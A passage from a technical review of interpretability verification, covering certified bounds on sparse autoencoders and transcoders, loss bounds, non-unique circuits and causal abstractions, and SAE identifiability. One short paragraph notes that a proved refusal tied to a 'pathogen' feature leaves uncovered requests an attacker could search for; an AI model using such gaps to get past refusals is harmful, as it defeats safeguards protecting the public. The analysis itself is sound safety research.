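| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.35 | 0.54 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.30 |
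| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 0.42 / 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 / 0.37 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.12 |

These are the lowest scores the search found in each box, so the true minimum may be lower. But the search could choose any vector in the box, including ones that combine entries from different paraphrases and may not correspond to any text. The table therefore measures stability over the box, and real rewording may change the features less.

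A stand-in can be accurate even if its features are unstable. GPT-2 itself changes its next-token prediction on 21 per cent of the mildest paraphrases, and when the model's computation changes, an accurate stand-in should show different features. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure the gap between the stand-in and the model.

They do this with a verifier called CORA. In a box with centre c and half-widths rⱼ, the value of unit i before φ is applied lies within Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ of wᵢ·c + bᵢ, and it reaches both ends of that range. CORA replaces φ on this range with a line of slope mᵢ plus an interval that contains the error. The slopes form a diagonal matrix D. For GPT-2, the product W_dec D W_enc is only 768 by 768, so CORA never has to handle a set in 24,576 dimensions. For a transcoder, CORA also encloses the MLP block and subtracts one result from the other, so the parts that agree cancel.

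A typical run takes 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also used Lean to check the steps they added to the verifier. This precaution is sensible because a similar check showed, after *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was accepted, that one of its theorems relied on too weak an assumption.

They prove an upper bound on the largest gap and search for points that give a lower bound. For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, the upper bound is typically below 1, which is similar to how far paraphrasing moves the model's own activations. The gap is generally larger for transcoders, which have to reproduce a computation and not just their input. In all five model families, the SAE's gap widens in later layers.

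A small gap also may not show which features are active. For Llama 3.2 1B at layer 1, the median bounds place the largest gap between 0.055 and 0.225 for one synonym substitution, and between 0.187 and 1.935 for full rewrites. For the rewrites, the verifier could not determine whether each of 131,037 of the SAE's 131,072 features was active. It could still bound the error because exactly 32 features pass the TopK step, whichever they are.

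### Retraining the stand-in for verification

Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's SAE at layer 6 to tighten the bound. Their *verification-aware* training adds the size of the verifier's error set to the loss, so the SAE learns to keep its error small over a whole box. The median proved bound fell by about 90 per cent. They also express this as a reduction in volume by a factor of 10⁷⁷⁹, which is equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in each of 768 dimensions.

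The bound is still large after retraining, with a median of 50.5, even though no entry in the median box varies by more than 0.69 on either side of the centre. A separate test used boxes of the same width for every sentence. The table gives the median proved bound, and "adversarial" means training on the worst points that a search found.

| Half-width of box | Original SAE | Adversarial training | Verification-aware training |
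|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.22 | 30.38 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.59 | 40.26 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 173.97 | 94.60 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

In the smallest box, retraining made the bound almost three times looser. The activations barely move there, so most of the bound of 30 is probably ordinary reconstruction error. Retraining seems to produce an SAE that is less accurate at the centre of a box but loses accuracy more slowly away from it. Ladner and Althoff likewise attribute the result to the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The retrained SAE is also sparser, with about 14 active features instead of 74. They consider this an advantage for interpretation.

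Retraining did little to stabilise the features. Of the 20 strongest, only two or three provably stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The test counts a feature as safe if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value. The test is sound, but it treats the features as if they varied independently. For example, if one feature has the value x and another x − 0.1, with x between 0 and 1, their ranges overlap even though the first is always larger. Comparing features in pairs, as the inequalities of a TopK cell do, would avoid this problem and might certify more of them.

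Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff build each box from activations they recorded at that layer, so they don't prove that the activations for an untested paraphrase would fall inside it. To verify the whole model, they propose to show that each block maps every input in its box to an output inside the next block's box, but they have not yet done so. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this, and larger boxes would loosen the bounds further.

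### Similar outputs from a different computation

A replacement for part of a network could also produce nearly the right outputs by a different computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this by comparing Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in each input affects each output. Their similarity score is 1 for matrices equal up to scale and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder scored only about 0.3 against the MLP block it imitates.

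Nearly all of this similarity came from transcoder features that copy a single neuron of the block. Those features alone also scored about 0.3, while the rest together scored about 0.05. Across 13 transcoders, such copies made up roughly half or more of the feature activity in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the copies involved in addition reduced the model's accuracy at sums from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

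Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons may be a better basis for interpretation than most researchers think, at least when strongly active. Over their full range of activation, though, neurons mix meanings more than transcoder features do. Transcoders also have features for specific pairs of words that no single neuron represents cleanly. It is unclear whether the model itself uses these features.

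A strong enough version of Ladner and Althoff's certificate would also limit how much the slopes of the block and the transcoder differ. Suppose both are affine on a box of half-width r, and their outputs differ by at most δ on that box. Then, for each output, the absolute differences between their slopes add up to at most δ/r. If δ were tiny compared with r, the two would have to compute the output in nearly the same way. If δ were much larger than r, the bound would barely constrain the slopes.

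### A bound on the average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal test an SAE by how much the model's loss changes when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. They also restrict the SAE to a pool G of features, collected by running it on 2.24 million tokens of separate text. Their inequality is

R(M) ≤ R(M_G) + ε + Δη.

R(M) is the original model's true average loss, and R(M_G) is the true average loss with the restricted SAE inserted. The second term, ε, is the average absolute change in loss when the full SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. η is the probability that a new text needs a feature outside G, and Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses.

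The proof has two steps. Inserting the SAE changes the loss by ε on average, so the original model's average loss can exceed the altered model's by at most ε. Restricting the features then changes nothing unless a text activates an excluded feature, in which case the loss changes by at most Δ. All three terms on the right are averages, so we can estimate them from samples and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of each estimate.

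For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with 10,000 samples, the bound of 7.919 bits mentioned earlier is the sum of the altered model's loss (6.206), the change in loss (0.915), the contribution of the missing features (0.049) and the three margins (0.748 in total). A tight bound requires a large pool. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal collected the pool from an eighth of the text, η rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and the bound rose to 12.054 bits.

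The table compares bounds for three models. The "stricter" bound adds a penalty so that the margin for the altered model's loss holds simultaneously for every pool of the same size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say that ordinary certification doesn't need this penalty, and include it as a stress test.

| Model and layer | Samples | Direct bound | Through the SAE | Stricter | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
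| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 2,000 | 7.617 | 9.179 | 13.962 | 15.617 |
| Gemma-2B, 12 | 3,008 | 6.338 | 8.340 | 16.906 | 17.966 |
| Llama-3-8B, 30 | 5,008 | 5.593 | 8.240 | 16.464 | 16.969 |

Even the stricter bound is non-vacuous for all three, meaning it is below the loss from blind guessing. They chose the sample sizes after seeing the results, taking the first they tried at which this happened, so the 95 per cent confidence doesn't account for the choice.

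The direct bound applies Hoeffding's inequality to the model's own loss. It is tighter because the bound through the SAE counts the reconstruction error twice. The SAE raises the altered model's loss, by about 0.92 bits for Llama-3-8B, and the inequality then adds ε to bound the original model's loss. But the direct bound would be the same if the SAE produced random noise, so it provides no evidence about the SAE. The bound through the SAE is low only if the SAE preserves much of what the model needs to predict text.

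However, a bound only has to beat blind guessing to be non-vacuous, which is an easy test. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the SAE raises the loss from 5.3 to 8.7 bits, and the altered model's top prediction matches the original's only 36 per cent of the time, but the bound is still non-vacuous with enough samples. The term ε is more informative by itself. At layer 30, ε plus its margin limits the average change in loss to at most about 1.18 bits, but the top predictions still agree only 67 per cent of the time.

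Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also reassigned the activation strengths to randomly chosen features, keeping the number and strength of active features the same. The loss changed far more than before, so the particular directions matter as well as the sparsity. They point out that a dictionary with no human-readable features could pass this test too.

### Why the two papers disagree about later layers

Ladner and Althoff find that stand-ins become less faithful in later layers, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal find the opposite for Llama-3-8B. The last column of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's results shows the value that the bound through the SAE would approach with unlimited samples. For the first four layers, this value is no better than the 16.97 bits from blind guessing, so those layers would fail however many samples were used.

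| Layer | Change in loss (bits) | Same top prediction | Bound with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

GPT-2 is the only model that appears in both papers. On it, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's bound through the SAE hardly changes with depth, while Ladner and Althoff's gap widens.

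One reason is that Ladner and Althoff measure the gap in raw units. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the length of the activation vector grows 4.3-fold across the layers it analysed in GPT-2 Small and 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B. If activations grow from about 10 in an early layer to about 40 in a later one, while the error grows from 1 to 3, the raw error triples but the relative error falls from about 10% to 7.5%. The relative error matters more to the rest of the model because each block rescales the vector before using it. Their norm also depends on the single worst entry, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a few outlier dimensions in the residual stream with unusually large values.

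In GPT-2, the proved bound rises from below 1 at layer 1 to roughly 500 at layer 6, far more than the activations grow, so scale can't be the whole explanation. The boxes probably also widen with depth, since every block adds its own response to the changed words. At a fixed layer, making the box ten times wider raised the bound about 29-fold. In Gemma 2 2B, the JumpReLU thresholds tend to rise with depth, which makes the SAE's jumps larger. Ladner and Althoff stress that the lower bound on the gap rises too, so the trend isn't just a weakness of the verifier. But they compute that lower bound in the same raw units and over the same boxes, so scale and box width could contribute to its rise as well.

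Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's measure depends on how much of the model comes after the SAE. An error at layer 4 passes through nearly the whole network, while an error at layer 30 passes through almost no further layers. To separate this effect from the quality of the reconstruction, they compared the original and altered models a fixed number of blocks after the SAE. Errors at late layers were smaller from the start and grew less, while errors at early layers grew severely within one or two blocks.

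The set-up may partly explain why the early layers failed. For comparability, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 active features in every SAE, although the SAEs for Llama-3-8B were built for 192. At layer 30, allowing 128 active features reduced the number of samples needed for the stricter bound from about 5,000 to about 1,000. Nobody knows how much the early layers would improve with all 192.

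Other experiments confirm that a reconstruction's distance from the true activations may not predict its effect on the model's loss. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that SAE reconstructions change the model's predictions more than random points at the same distance. Much of this difference disappeared when the comparison points were more like real activations, but the result varied by layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only an MLP block's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the output. This method reconstructed the output less accurately than a transcoder but preserved the model's predictions better.

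The two findings are therefore compatible. A reconstruction at a late layer can be far from the true activations in raw units and still barely affect the next token, because little computation remains. Reading features at a given layer requires an error that is small relative to the activations there, and neither paper reports this relative error. Dividing Ladner and Althoff's gaps by the size of the activations at each layer would show how much of their trend comes from activation size. Measuring the change in loss over their boxes, instead of on ordinary text, would show how much is due to the choice of inputs.

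## Whether features and circuits are uniquely determined

A certificate for a circuit concerns particular components of a particular network, so it stays true even if a different circuit passes the same test. But researchers usually want to talk about *the* circuit for a task or *the* feature for a concept, which requires ruling out alternatives. Both a single network and a single function can have several descriptions that pass the test.

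### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

The function that a ReLU network computes doesn't fully determine its weights, because we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. In the two-neuron network y = 2h1 − h2, for example, we can replace h1 with ReLU(10x1 − 10x2) and its output weight of 2 with 0.2. The neuron still switches on at x1 = x2 and contributes the same amount to y, so the four triangles keep their activation patterns and affine maps.

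The activations do change. At (0.9, 0.3), the activation vector goes from (0.6, 0.2) to (6, 0.2), and its angle to the h1 axis shrinks from 18 degrees to 2. Any claim about lengths or angles in activation space, such as how similar two feature directions are, therefore depends on each neuron's scale. The function the network computes doesn't determine these scales, though training may, for instance by penalising large weights.

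Adding neurons that cancel, by contrast, can split polytopes without changing the output. Suppose we give the original network two more neurons that both compute ReLU(x1 − ½), with output weights 1 and −1. The line x1 = ½ then cuts the top and bottom triangles in half, which makes six polytopes instead of four.

| Description | After rescaling a neuron | After adding a cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
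| Outputs, and any bound on them | same | same |
| Affine pieces of the function | same | same |
| Polytopes and activation patterns | same | more of them |
| Circuit of h1 and h2, with all else set to zero | still exact | still exact |
| Lengths and angles of activation vectors | different | different |

A greedy search for circuits can still include the pair by mistake. Removing only one of the new neurons changes the output by up to ½, so a search with a tolerance below ½ keeps both and returns all four neurons.

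Apart from such changes, researchers can often recover a ReLU network's parameters and architecture from its outputs, as Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) note in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*. Interpretability researchers already know the weights, so their harder problem is that many explanations can fit the same network even when its weights are fixed.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

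An explanation of a network often consists of an algorithm with a few named variables and a claim about where the network stores each one. *Causal abstraction* is a precise account of when such an explanation is correct. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

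One of their examples is a task from animal psychology: given two pairs of objects, decide whether both pairs show the same relation, "same" or "different". If each object is 0 or 1, an algorithm can set B1 to 1 when x1 = x2, set B2 to 1 when x3 = x4, and answer yes when B1 = B2. The following ReLU network, simplified from theirs, does the same task:

p1 = ReLU(x1 − x2),  p2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),  p3 = ReLU(x3 − x4),  p4 = ReLU(x4 − x3),

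y = ReLU(p1 + p2 − p3 − p4) + ReLU(p3 + p4 − p1 − p2).

Its answer is yes when y = 0. In the proposed explanation, p1 and p2 together store B1, which is 1 when p1 = p2, and p3 and p4 store B2 in the same way.

An *interchange intervention* tests this by copying in values from another input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match and y is 0. On (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs, so p1 = 1 and p2 = 0. If we run the network on the first input but copy in these two values, y becomes 1 and the answer changes to no. Copying B1 = 0 from the second input into the algorithm also changes its answer to no, so the network and the algorithm agree.

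A wrong explanation can fail this test. Suppose someone claims that p1 alone stores B1. On (0, 1, 0, 0), the first pair differs but p1 is 0. Copying only p1 into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) changes nothing, so the network still outputs yes when the algorithm would output no.

In general, let τ translate the network's values into the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

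τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. The abstraction is *constructive* if each variable has its own separate set of neurons. Experimenters usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

Trained networks seldom store variables in separate neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on the pairs task did not match the algorithm neuron by neuron, but matched it after researchers rotated the activation space of a hidden layer. Their definition therefore allows an invertible change of coordinates before matching.

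### How many explanations fit one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained a network that computes the XOR of two inputs. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it is small enough to search exhaustively.

They first listed every circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then tried to assign a logic gate to each neuron in these 85 circuits, choosing a threshold to turn its activation into 0 or 1. Applying the gates had to give the same 0s and 1s as running the network and thresholding its activations.

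A single neuron can often take more than one label. For example, ReLU(x1 + x2) is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are 1. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Later neurons may rule out one of these labels, but the circuits still had an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, and 45,543 in total.

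Méloux and colleagues then started from the algorithm, taking two of the 56 logical formulas for XOR that could fit in the network. For each one, they searched for sets of neurons that matched the formula's variables under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Even the stricter causal test therefore did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

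Some of these explanations differ only slightly. Adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and the count includes both. Requiring the smallest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one in their experiments. The toy network discussed under minimal circuits also had two minimal circuits that shared no nodes.

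Larger networks had far more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of causal matches rose from 8 to 3,700. The labelled-circuit figures are undercounts because that search covered only the sparser circuits. No network had just one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had just one causal match.

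Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, as one might expect if the network has less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when combined with all of the earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many.

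Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions from different starting points. This defence is reasonable for practical purposes, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that an explanation describes what the network actually does.

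One way to reason formally without a unique explanation is to prove something that holds for every acceptable one. The blocking sets described earlier do this for circuits, but only if the faithfulness test is monotonic, and real networks rarely meet the conditions for monotonicity.

### Any algorithm, with a flexible enough map

The change of coordinates creates a more serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed in each layer, a network matches every algorithm for its task under all interchange interventions. They assume that:

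- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations;
- every layer has activation vectors that lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables one neuron, with at least one left over in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

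The theorem works because the activations determine the input, so a complicated enough map can calculate any variable from them. The map can write that variable in one coordinate and keep everything else in the spare coordinates. If an experimenter then changes that coordinate, the inverse map can send the result to an activation vector that leads to the answer the algorithm would give, even if the network does not normally use the variable to reach its answer.

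The two-neuron network doesn't meet these assumptions, because it loses information when it maps its whole left-hand triangle to the activation vector (0, 0). Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all information about their input, if one ignores rounding, and argue that trained models nearly do so. The last assumption also limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network.

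Their experiments even matched networks to algorithms for tasks the networks could not do. On the pairs task, with lists of four numbers as the objects, a flexible non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent for a small network with random weights. Another task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Ann. The algorithm for this task has one yes-or-no variable, which records whether the giver is the first person named.

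On this task, they tested language models from the Pythia family. The largest had 410 million parameters and began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. With an eight-layer non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect at every stage, including before any training. With a linear map, accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect match gives no information about the network. There is no agreed way to choose how complex the maps can be between these extremes.

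### Attempts to make the test stricter

The most common reply is to restrict which maps are allowed. Geiger and colleagues argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. They knew of no causal variable represented non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do have some. But in experiments by Sutter and colleagues, even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

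Testing on new data also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the non-linear map's accuracy on the sentence task fell to a low level. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable. They regard the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme case of overfitting, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that the map can be learned from limited data. High accuracy on unseen names would be better evidence, but it would not prove that the match is unique.

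Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, divide the coordinates into blocks, one for each concept, and consider interventions that set whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on these blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of coordinates in which the labels move with them. Rescaling a neuron is a change within a block, so it preserves all these abstractions even though it alters angles.

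Mixing two blocks can destroy an abstraction. Suppose the bits X1 and X2 store separate concepts, and we replace them with Y1 = X1 XOR X2 and Y2 = X2. Setting X1 to 0 now means setting Y1 equal to Y2, which is not an intervention that sets one block to a fixed value. Reading the first concept also requires both new bits. Some abstractions survive mixing, so the theorem limits only what is safe in every case. It also assumes an abstraction that already holds and doesn't show which abstraction is right.

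*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking an explanation's intermediate steps as well as its output. The network and the explanation must have the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's state after each step into the explanation's terms, and a function γ translates back. Four axioms require agreement on all but a fraction ε of inputs from a given distribution.

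| Axiom | What must agree at each step i |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | the network's translated state and the explanation's state, after each has run steps 1 to i |
| Component equivalence | the same, but the explanation runs only step i, starting from the network's translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | the network's normal output and its output when the explanation replaces steps 1 to i |
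| Component replaceability | the network's normal output and its output when the explanation replaces only step i |

The prefix axioms are necessary because errors that are small at each step can add up. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from test inputs and report an upper limit on it with 95 per cent confidence, so their guarantees are statistical.

They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables have a solution. In their explanation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer test the formula under various assignments of true and false, and the model answers yes if any of those neurons is strongly active. They described these neurons in two ways, as lists of assignments that switch the neuron on and as more complicated decision trees.

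A test of outputs alone would have favoured the simple lists, although they described the neurons less accurately than the trees did. Substituting the lists for the model's steps changed its answer on at most 0.3 per cent of formulas, compared with 1.3 per cent for the trees. But the lists gave the wrong internal state on up to 31 per cent of formulas, compared with 18 per cent for the trees.

The result also depends on which differences between internal states are counted. Palumbo and colleagues checked a known explanation of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values in one step to one decimal place, the limit on ε rose to 1, the worst possible value.

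The axioms rule out matching a random network to a task it can't do, because the explanation has to give the same answers as the network. But if α and γ can be any functions and no layer loses information, the axioms allow every algorithm that gives those answers in the right number of steps. α can recover the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's state from it. γ can return the activations for any input that leads to that state, and the network will then give the right answer. Checking internal steps therefore helps only if the translations are simple, as most of Palumbo and colleagues' translations are. Palumbo and colleagues describe their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient.

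### When two sparse autoencoders find the same features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) face a similar question, although they don't begin with an algorithm. Retraining an SAE from a different random start may produce different features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two runs on unlimited data from the same distribution give nearly the same directions and activation strengths, apart from the order and sign of the features. Because this definition doesn't depend on what the features mean, anyone can test it by training twice.

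Two SAEs can have the same dictionary of directions and still reconstruct a vector perfectly from entirely different features. For example, suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5, and two features are active at a time. The vector (3, 3) is 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, but it is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. The paper proves that dictionaries with this problem exist for any number of active features from two upwards, as long as there is room for them.

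It also proves that near-identifiability follows if both SAEs meet certain conditions. The inputs must be bounded, and the main requirements are:

- The directions must be sufficiently distinct. For any two inputs, let z be any list of strengths that uses only features active on at least one of them, and let D be the matrix of directions. Then ‖Dz‖² must lie between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖², for a fixed δ below 1.
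- Features must occur in varied combinations. For each feature, there must be two sets of active features that have only that feature in common.
- The strengths within each active set must vary enough.
- The reconstruction error must be small on every input.

The four-direction dictionary fails the first condition if both pairs occur, because its directions add up to zero when multiplied by the nonzero strengths (3, 3, −√5, −√5).

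The proof is geometric and uses the fact that the vectors one active set can produce form a flat patch. When both SAEs reconstruct inputs accurately, and inputs that activate the features in a set S at varied strengths in one SAE all activate the set T in the other, the patches for S and T must nearly coincide. In the first SAE, two patches whose active sets share only one feature meet in a line along that feature's direction. The matching patches in the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which identifies the corresponding feature there.

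However, the SAEs in the experiments are far from meeting the last condition. With 40 active features, the theorem requires an error below about 0.7 per cent of the input's length, even with the most favourable values for its other constants. The table shows results for SAEs with 4,096 features, trained on a layer of the language model Pythia-160M. The inputs have length 1, so the lowest squared error, 0.148, corresponds to a typical error of about 38 per cent. Overlap is the Jaccard index of the features active in the two runs.

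| SAE | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| TopK with negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| the same, with a penalty for indistinct directions | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| the same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For ordinary TopK SAEs, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active features. Allowing negative strengths raises the number to about 31, probably because one feature can then represent two opposite directions. The penalty made the directions more distinct, as intended, but reduced the overlap. In DINOv2, an image model, the penalty increased the overlap. The most powerful encoder had the lowest error in Pythia but also the lowest overlap, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in training.

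On artificial data made from a known random dictionary, the same encoder reached an overlap of 0.997, even though its error of roughly 3 per cent was still too large for the theorem to apply. This suggests that an SAE can be stable when its data consist of a few active features, but real activations may not have that structure.

### An assumption that Lean showed to be too weak

The condition about varied strengths was wrong in the accepted conference version of the paper. It required, for each active set of k features, k inputs with sufficiently different strengths. The researchers found the mistake when they translated the proofs into Lean with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

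The proof works only if those k inputs also share an active set in the second SAE, which the old condition didn't guarantee. Suppose two features are active in the first SAE, and their strengths are always in the ratio 2 to 1 or 1 to 2. One input with each ratio makes a sufficiently varied pair. But the second SAE could use one active set for all the inputs with the first ratio and another for those with the second. Each of its patches would then only have to contain a line, not the whole plane, so the patches in the two SAEs need not match.

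The new condition requires the strengths to fill a region of positive volume, with at least some minimum probability density throughout. The two ratios in the example give only two lines, which have no area, so the condition excludes them. If the second SAE has N possible active sets, at least one of them must cover at least 1/N of the volume. Points that fill a positive volume can't all lie in a line or plane of lower dimension, so they include k sufficiently varied inputs.

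This repairs the theorem but makes its guarantee extremely weak. There are about 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active features out of 4,096, so the proof can rely on only one part in 10⁹⁶ of the volume. As a result, the error that the theorem allows is less than 10⁻³⁸⁰⁰ of the input's length. Real inputs are probably much more varied than this worst case, and proving this would give a better bound. Without such a proof, the theorem mainly shows that the features of two SAEs converge as their errors go to zero.

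Formalisation also showed that the theorem assumed more than it needed in two places. It doesn't need any two features to occur in active sets that have nothing in common, and the strengths don't have to be the best possible for each active set. The formal version avoids probability and starts from a substitute for the new condition, so Lean did not check the step from the condition to its substitute, which still relies on an ordinary written proof.

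## From a proved statement to what a feature means

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could agree on every feature and researchers could still have mislabelled all of them. Getting from a proof about an internal part of a network to a statement about a concept takes four steps:

1. The description matches the network on the inputs in question.
2. It singles out one internal object, such as a direction, an activation pattern or a circuit.
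3. That object stands for a concept, such as "digit 1".
4. A proof about the object is therefore a proof about how the network treats the concept.

Certificates and error bounds can support the first step. The second step is weaker because many explanations can fit one network. The third is a different kind of step because it compares something inside the network with something outside it.

### What the third step requires

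Let N be the set of inputs that activate the object, and C the set of inputs to which the concept applies. Suppose someone proves that a model refuses every request that activates a unit labelled "pathogen". It follows that the model refuses every request about pathogens only if N contains all of C, because the proof doesn't cover pathogen requests that don't activate the unit. If N also contains requests that aren't about pathogens, the conclusion still holds, but the model will refuse those requests too, even harmless ones. If someone instead proves that the model refuses only requests in N, it follows that the model refuses only pathogen requests, provided C contains all of N.

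If the unit misses 1 per cent of C, the proof still covers 99 per cent of ordinary pathogen requests. But someone who wants to get past the refusal can search for the other 1 per cent.

The usual way of labelling units checks neither condition. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers look for a pattern in the examples that activate a unit most strongly. These examples all come from N, so they can't reveal members of C that the unit misses. They also leave out weaker activations, where the unit may respond to something else.

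Zhang and colleagues tested this on a concept with an exact definition, the first letter of a token. They used 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they found the most selective unit that was active on at least 70 per cent of the tokens starting with it. Only 5 per cent of these units roughly matched their letter. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "b near the start". A rule describing this unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens. On the whole vocabulary, its F1 score was only 0.55, where 1 would mean that it missed no tokens and wrongly included none. So a label can pass a test on held-out tokens and still be wrong about much of what the unit does.

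### Concepts with a formula

The third step is easiest when the concept is a formula in the network's own inputs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies networks that learn Boolean formulas. Each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). One ReLU neuron can compute "x3 and x6" exactly, as ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

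In *feature-channel coding*, a network computes each such "and" on several neurons at once. These neurons are the feature's code, and codes can overlap. Suppose the codes for "x2 and x4" and "x7 and x9" share one neuron. That neuron computes ReLU(x2 + x4 + x7 + x9 − 1), so it is active when only x2 and x7 are true, even though neither feature is present. The other neurons in both codes stay off. Because only a small part of each code is active, the next layer can separate this case from one in which a feature is present.

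Adler and colleagues found that ordinary training produces such codes. They trained one network, with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons, to detect whether both inputs were true in at least one of eight separate pairs. Its code for "x3 and x11" consisted of six neurons with positive weights on both inputs. One of the six also belonged to the codes for three other pairs, so anyone who labelled it from examples would have found it polysemantic. Other neurons had negative output weights and pushed the output towards false. They tended to give the two inputs in a pair weights of opposite sign, so the inputs' contributions cancelled when both were true.

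With these codes, one can read the formula from the weights without running the network. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated most closely with its own. This recovered nearly all the pairs whenever the network had enough training data to learn the formula well.

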